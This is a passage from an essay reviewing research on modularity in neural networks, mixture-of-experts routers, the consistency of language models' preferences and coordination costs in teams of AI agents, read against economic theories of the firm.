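Engineers usually train the connection strengths, or weights, of neural networks without any penalty for connections. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, asked whether such networks form clusters anyway. They divided each network into 12 groups and scored it by adding up the share of each group's connection weight that led outside the group. Simple networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, so on average about 86 per cent of a group's weight led outside it.

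Training usually lowered this score. Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and measured again to check whether a few very strong connections alone explained the drop. Networks trained with pruning, which deletes weak connections, or dropout, which switches units off at random, were often more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Results for small image-recognition networks were mixed, but several large ones were more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

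These comparisons are relative. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper on the same question, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Csordás and colleagues looked for the weights behind particular skills, because clusters do not show what each part of a network does. They froze a trained network and searched for the weights it could lose while still performing one subtask. In networks that had learned to add and multiply, the two operations used largely separate weights in the middle layers.

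The networks were much worse at reusing a skill. In another experiment, they had to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. After the researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum, one type of network got only 2 per cent of the first sums right but 100 per cent of the second, because it had learned addition separately for each sum.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because both pairs of numbers would have to reach the same adder in the same format. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for delivering the numbers, so it has to use the same kind of weights that do the calculation.

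Each adder is therefore a specific asset that cannot be used on the other pair of numbers. Training did not produce a common format for the two pairs, even though that would have let one adder replace both.

### How scarce do connections have to be?

Béna and Goodman found that connections between two groups of units may have to be extremely scarce before the groups specialise. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), an earlier version of the work, used groups of 100 units. On two of its three measures, specialisation began to rise only when *Q* was above 0.49, which meant fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between them in each direction. Networks with a *Q* of 0.35 could have almost no specialisation.

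In the 2025 experiments, groups also specialised less when the two digits tended to match, because one digit then provided information about the other. When both groups saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each group was too small to recognise both by itself.

Specialisation also changed from moment to moment. Before the groups communicated, each carried information mainly about its own digit. If they had many connections, they became less specialised as soon as they exchanged signals. A researcher who measured the network only once could therefore find it specialised or not, depending on when they measured it.

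One arrangement produced something close to an arbiter. When each group had its own output and the more confident group gave the answer, one group often ended up making all the decisions while the other supplied information. But the designers had built in the winner-takes-all rule, and they trained only the winning group directly on each result, which may have helped an early winner keep winning.

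*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization in recurrent neural networks* reports a similar need for outside pressure. When its networks were trained only to remember two independent streams of information, their units responded to a mixture of both. The two halves of a network specialised only when training also penalised them for carrying the same information, and their functions separated before their wiring did.

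Severe limits on connections can also separate skills in language models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on computer code and repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

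One circuit closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, and another records whether the mark was single or double. A later part of the model finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit needs only nine connections. The models could still do the tasks after the researchers disabled everything outside such circuits, but disabling the circuits instead made performance collapse.

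The circuits are still connected to the rest of the network. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to it, of which the task uses nine, so these components may also do other work. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that researchers could explain many of the remaining weights individually, far more than in ordinary models, where one weight can contribute to many circuits.

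For a model of a given size, having fewer connections brings this separation but also makes predictions worse. Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

### How a router divides work among experts

Many large language models save computing power in another way, by using a mixture-of-experts design. Most layers in these models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that activates only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, report that the ten highest-ranked models with published designs all worked this way.

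The router gives each expert a weight and keeps the *k* highest. Suppose four experts get weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and *k* is 2. The layer's output is then

0.5*E*₁ + 0.3*E*₂

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the outputs of the first two experts. The other two do no work on that token. Designers usually add a penalty to training when a few experts get most of the work.

Most evidence suggests that the experts in mixture-of-experts models don't each specialize in a subject such as law or chemistry. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, studied three models on questions from nine subject areas. In the layers they examined most closely, the same two to five experts received 30 to 70 per cent of the routing weight across subjects. These experts handled common words such as "the" and "which", while technical terms were spread over many others.

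In one model, disabling this group in a single layer cut the share of correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, depending on the layer. The researchers did not compare this with disabling equally busy experts outside the group. They also recorded the routing mainly at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions may end in similar ways whatever their subject. In any case, a group of experts can be used heavily across subjects without controlling the rest of the network.

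Experts may specialise in something narrower than a subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that experts in late layers often perform precise operations, such as closing brackets in mathematical notation. Ye and colleagues think single experts are the wrong unit to study. They traced the colon through 48 layers and found that it took different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in computer code. Each path had a consistent function, even though each expert on it might do several unrelated jobs.

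Experts can also come to specialise by subject if training encourages it. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) made all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts, on the assumption that a document usually stays on one subject. They gave the model no subject labels. When they kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. With an eighth of the experts, the falls were about 3 and 15 points.

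With all its experts in use, EMO did about as well as the ordinary model on general knowledge questions, but slightly worse on some other tests, including school mathematics. Ordinary training could therefore have produced an almost equally good model with separable experts, but it did not. As in the pixel experiments, a network could perform well whether its parts were separate or entangled.

### Is a router an arbiter?

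The experiments show that parts of a network can have separate functions, but not that these parts have separate goals. Experts normally train on one shared loss, so an expert has no objective of its own that it could improve by doing worse on the model's task.

As with the gates discussed earlier, the experts that a router selects most often also get the most training, which could make some experts dominant. However, the router chooses before the experts at that layer produce any output, so an expert's output cannot inflate its apparent value and get it selected for the current token. The output can affect the expert's selection only later, through the text that the model goes on to write.

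A router is more like a dispatcher than an arbiter. Its decision is binding, as an arbiter's is, because the experts can't override it. But it usually has no conflict to settle, because the experts make no competing proposals and the model adds together the outputs of those selected instead of choosing between them.

A router also shares control with the experts it selects. Each layer has its own router, and none controls the whole process. Ye and colleagues found that the information a router uses changes from layer to layer. The current router can't use much of the information that determines the next router's choice, and the experts help convert that information into a form the next router can use.

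Routers are also limited in how well they can select experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the experts that routers selected with other combinations that use the same amount of computing. The routers selected well when the model predicted the next token with high confidence. On uncertain tokens, which matter most in hard reasoning, better combinations existed, but the routers' scores did little to identify them.

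Yoon and colleagues trace this to the way routers learn. Training scores only the combination of experts that the router chose, so the router never learns how well the others would have done. A manager who always gives a job to the same employee has the same problem. In two models, retraining only the last router affected results on difficult mathematics problems.

Engineers add routers to networks to save computing power, and training determines only how a router divides the work. So even if we count a router as a simple arbiter, its presence is not evidence of whether networks tend to develop arbiters on their own.

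### What separates parts and what entangles them

Scarcity seems to have opposite effects in two of these experiments. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. The network used new weights for each task while it had spare ones, and shared weights between tasks only when the spare ones ran out. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, a shortage of units made groups of them specialise.

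Both results make sense if scarcity removes duplication. When a network has several copies of the same skill, a shortage of weights pushes it to share one. When two groups can both do the same two jobs, a shortage of units pushes them to divide the jobs. Scarce connections also limit how much information about one group's work can reach the other.

Separation is therefore most likely when subtasks differ, their inputs are largely independent, and connections or units are scarce. It is also more likely if goals change but keep the same subgoals, or if designers penalise overlap. Training that rewards only overall performance makes entanglement more likely. Much of this evidence comes from small networks, but EMO suggests that large language models also need some added pressure before their parts can work separately.

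This limits where the economic theory applies. Coase and Williamson could assume that a carmaker and its supplier were separate parties. A thoroughly entangled network may have no separate parties that could bargain with one another or obey an arbiter.

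## Do more capable systems have more unified preferences?

Researchers can test how consistently a network chooses even when nobody can identify separate parts in it. If capable minds tend towards a single set of preferences, more capable systems should make contradictory choices less often. Several groups have tested this on language models since 2025, with mixed results.

These experiments measure choices, not the mechanism behind them. Consistent choices are evidence of a single set of preferences but not of an arbiter, since John and David's pizza contract gave them a single set of preferences without an arbiter.

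### Choosing between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked them to choose one from each pair by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers usually repeated each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options.

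They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. They assumed that the utility of an outcome *x* varies around an average, *μ*ₓ, with variance *σ*ₓ². The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. If the averages are 2 apart, it should do so 98 per cent of the time.

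Utility functions fitted the answers of more capable models better, and those answers contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 per cent of triples, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

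Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and that this worked better in larger models. A large network therefore contains information about how it will rank outcomes, but it may not have a single mechanism that uses this information to settle conflicts.

One result from Mazeika and colleagues fits less well with growing unity. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums later followed a hyperbolic discount curve, and this kind of curve fitted better as models became more capable. As Ainslie emphasised, hyperbolic discounting can make preferences reverse as a reward gets closer. Mazeika and colleagues did not test for reversals, but a model could rank outcomes consistently at one date and still rank them differently at another.

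### Does the wording create the preference?

Critics object that a model's answers depend on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues had checked this by changing the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and two OpenAI models gave similar rankings each time. But every version forced the model to choose one of the options.

In the original study, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral answer, it chose "no preference" every time.

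This is a strong objection to the claim that GPT-4o values some nationalities more, but a weaker one to the claim that its preferences are consistent, because someone who values all lives equally also has a utility function. However, "no preference" can also mean that a ranking is incomplete. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports an experiment that let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. A forced choice hides such answers and can make a ranking look more complete than it is.

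Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, conclude that there is not enough evidence to treat language models as having stable preferences. They compare training to an incomplete contract, because a designer can't specify the right reward for every situation. If they are right, a model's choices may be least consistent in situations its training reward didn't cover.

### Better outcomes and hidden rankings

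*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes in a harder test. Each outcome was the middle of a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable, and models chose between every version and each of 30 other statements. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should still prefer the outcome when it is improved, so a model passed on a given ladder and statement if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

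When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. But they passed the test against other statements only about 60 per cent of the time. The table shows how often some of them passed, with and without reasoning before they answered:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
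| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every version of GPT-5.4, but the full-sized model did worse than Mini. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60 per cent of the time without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make their values more coherent, but did not test this.

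The test is strict because one small dip counts as a failure. But a model can easily pass by ignoring the improvements and always choosing the ladder's outcome, which produces no dips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed little from one version to the next, so some of its apparent coherence may be insensitivity to the improvements.

A model may also give inconsistent answers because it switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose it answers each question from one of three rankings, chosen at random: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. It will then choose A over B two thirds of the time, and B over C and C over A just as often. Its majority answers form a cycle, although each ranking is consistent.

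Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for mixtures of preference rankings in seven models. If a model has a single ranking plus independent random noise, and chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent, it should choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule more than chance could explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking.

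Google's Gemma 4 31B had more unified preferences than the smaller and older Gemma 3 12B about whom a driverless car should sacrifice, but less unified preferences about which jokes were funnier. In the driverless car dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4's choices, while Gemma 3's required about two. For the jokes, Gemma 4's choices required about three rankings and Gemma 3's required one.

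Several rankings do not have to come from several sets of values. It took about three rankings to account for how DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of American cities. Two of them put Denver third, while the most heavily weighted one put it 41st. This looks like confusion about Denver rather than a dispute between subagents. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models answer as if they had several rankings.

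Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, similarly found that no single utility function could reproduce six models' judgments about flights, apartments and hotels. But there the models were estimating what a described person would want, so the inconsistencies may be weak evidence about the models' own preferences.

### Preferences that do not motivate

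Even a consistent preference ranking may not affect much of what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to seven models and found that the functions predicted 94 per cent of new choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition.

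In 51 per cent of comparisons, about what chance would produce, blind judges preferred the work a model did for an outcome it ranked highly. Work written after a direct appeal for effort won 77 per cent of its comparisons, so the models were able to do better. Work that would fund a harmful cause won only about 40 per cent of the time against work with no cause attached, so at least some consequences affected how well the models did.

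This result counts against the idea that a single utility function drives everything a model does, because the rankings predict what a model chooses when asked but not how well it writes. It does not show that the rankings are meaningless, since a good translator might also work equally hard whichever charity received the prize.

### The hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. An AI that consistently pursued the wrong goal would tend to make the same mistake each time, whereas a "hot mess" would make different ones. They divided error into two parts:

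error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10, and a small model answers 14 half the time and 16 the other half. Its average is off by 5, so its bias² is 25. Each answer is 1 away from that average, so its variance is 1. Its incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is therefore 1/26, or about 4 per cent. A larger model answers 10 half the time and 12 the other half. Its bias² and variance are both 1, so its incoherence is 50 per cent. The two models' answers are equally scattered, but scatter accounts for a larger share of the larger model's error.

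The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety, and the researchers collected at least 30 answers to most of them. Models were more incoherent on questions that led them to reason for longer or take more actions, partly because those questions were harder. But longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones.

Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, larger ones were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were as incoherent or more so, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance.

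Averaging *E* independent answers reduces incoherence, because it cuts the variance to 1/*E* of its original value and leaves the bias unchanged. This is harder with actions, because an agent can't average an email it has already sent with other drafts.

### Where the results conflict

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* conflict less than their titles suggest. As a model improves, it can rank outcomes more consistently even as randomness accounts for a larger share of its remaining mistakes. A model also has fewer chances to drift when giving a one-letter answer than when doing a long programming task.

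Reasoning appears to help in one study and harm in another, but Hägele and colleagues also found that allowing more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in most of the models they tested. An unusually long attempt may mean that the model has already gone wrong, while allowing more time for every attempt gives the model a chance to notice and correct mistakes.

The disagreement about scale is harder to resolve. Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency rose with capability, and Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern, although both forced models to choose between similar statements. The results may differ partly because Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as 500 million parameters, while Ajayi and colleagues' smallest had 3 billion. Consistency might rise until a model understands the questions and then depend more on how its developers trained it. To check this, researchers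 would need to run both tests on the same models.

The evidence suggests that larger models produce few outright preference cycles in simple choices. However, current models are still inconsistent on more demanding tests, and making them larger does not reliably fix this.

### Slime moulds, ants and dinner guests

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that humans can be less consistent than simpler animals because they weigh more considerations. One of his examples, from the economist Amartya Sen, is a dinner guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but, out of politeness, takes nothing if only one is left. The guest chooses an apple over nothing only when there is a second apple, which breaks the standard rule of rational choice that adding an option should not change how someone ranks the others.

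Stanovich also pointed out that people care about what their choices symbolise and have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish she didn't. A rat presumably has no such wish about its desire for food, so it has one fewer source of conflict.

The main difficulty for this argument is that simple organisms break the same rule. In 2002, Sharoni Shafir and colleagues found that adding a third option changed how honeybees and grey jays chose between two others. In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found the same effect in a slime mould, a single-celled organism, when it had to trade off better food against exposure to light. Its preferences nevertheless formed no cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar combination in language models, whose choices were almost free of cycles but depended on what else was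 available.

Slime moulds show such inconsistency without having complicated values such as politeness, so these cannot be its only cause. It may also come from comparing options with each other instead of judging each one separately. Stanovich's argument still explains why greater intelligence need not bring greater consistency. It also fits Ajayi and colleagues' finding that models with reasoning passed 89 per cent of tests about life and species but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom, where more considerations compete.

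An ant colony can choose more consistently than its members, even though no ant decides for the colony. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt reported in 2011 that an inferior third nest site could change how individual ants chose between two others, but did not change the choices of whole colonies. This is probably because most ants in a colony visit only one site, so few compare sites directly.

*The Hot Mess of AI* also includes a small survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single goal explained their behaviour. The entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. But the survey measures opinions, and people may see more contradictions in a politician than in a beetle because they know more about politicians.

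### Teams of AI agents

Transaction costs are easiest to observe in teams of AI agents, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures them in tokens.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work without communicating, and the system combines their results. A centralised team has an orchestrator that checks the other agents' work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate and vote. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents talk to each other directly.

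Coordination added many turns. A single agent took about 7 per task, a centralised team about 28 and a hybrid team about 44. The hybrid teams' extra discussion did not reliably improve their results over those of centralised teams.

The best arrangement depended on the task. Central coordination improved results by about 81 per cent on financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate pieces. On web browsing, decentralised teams gained about 9 per cent and centralised ones almost nothing. When each step depended closely on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Closely linked work was therefore best left undivided, whereas Williamson's theory would lead us to expect that such work has the greatest need for a manager.

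Central checking limited mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes error-amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. It offers a simple model of the difference, in which five agents each have a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake and one mistake ruins the result. Without checks, the team fails 41 per cent of the time, about four times as often as one agent. If an orchestrator catches and corrects three quarters of the mistakes, the team fails 12 per cent of the time.

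However, this model cannot explain the factor of 17.2. If agents make mistakes independently, a team of n agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent, so a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. When the 2025 study varied team size, its largest teams had nine. Mistakes in those teams may have compounded, or the two works may define errors differently. The advantage also comes from checking rather than from authority alone, since agents in a decentralised team can catch mistakes by challenging each other.

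Teams of AI agents led by an orchestrator are weak evidence about how a single mind is organized. Each agent is a complete model that could attempt the whole task alone, unlike a part of a mind such as the visual system, which can't plan a meal. The agents also exchange text, while the parts of one network pass signals directly. Finally, engineers put the orchestrator there, as they do with routers, so its presence doesn't show that one would emerge through learning.

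Trust can also work differently between AI agents. Hadfield and Koh note that these agents might base their decisions on each other's source code, which in theory lets them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Human traders usually need courts or reputations to cooperate in such cases, and the parts of a brain have no obvious way to read each other's code.
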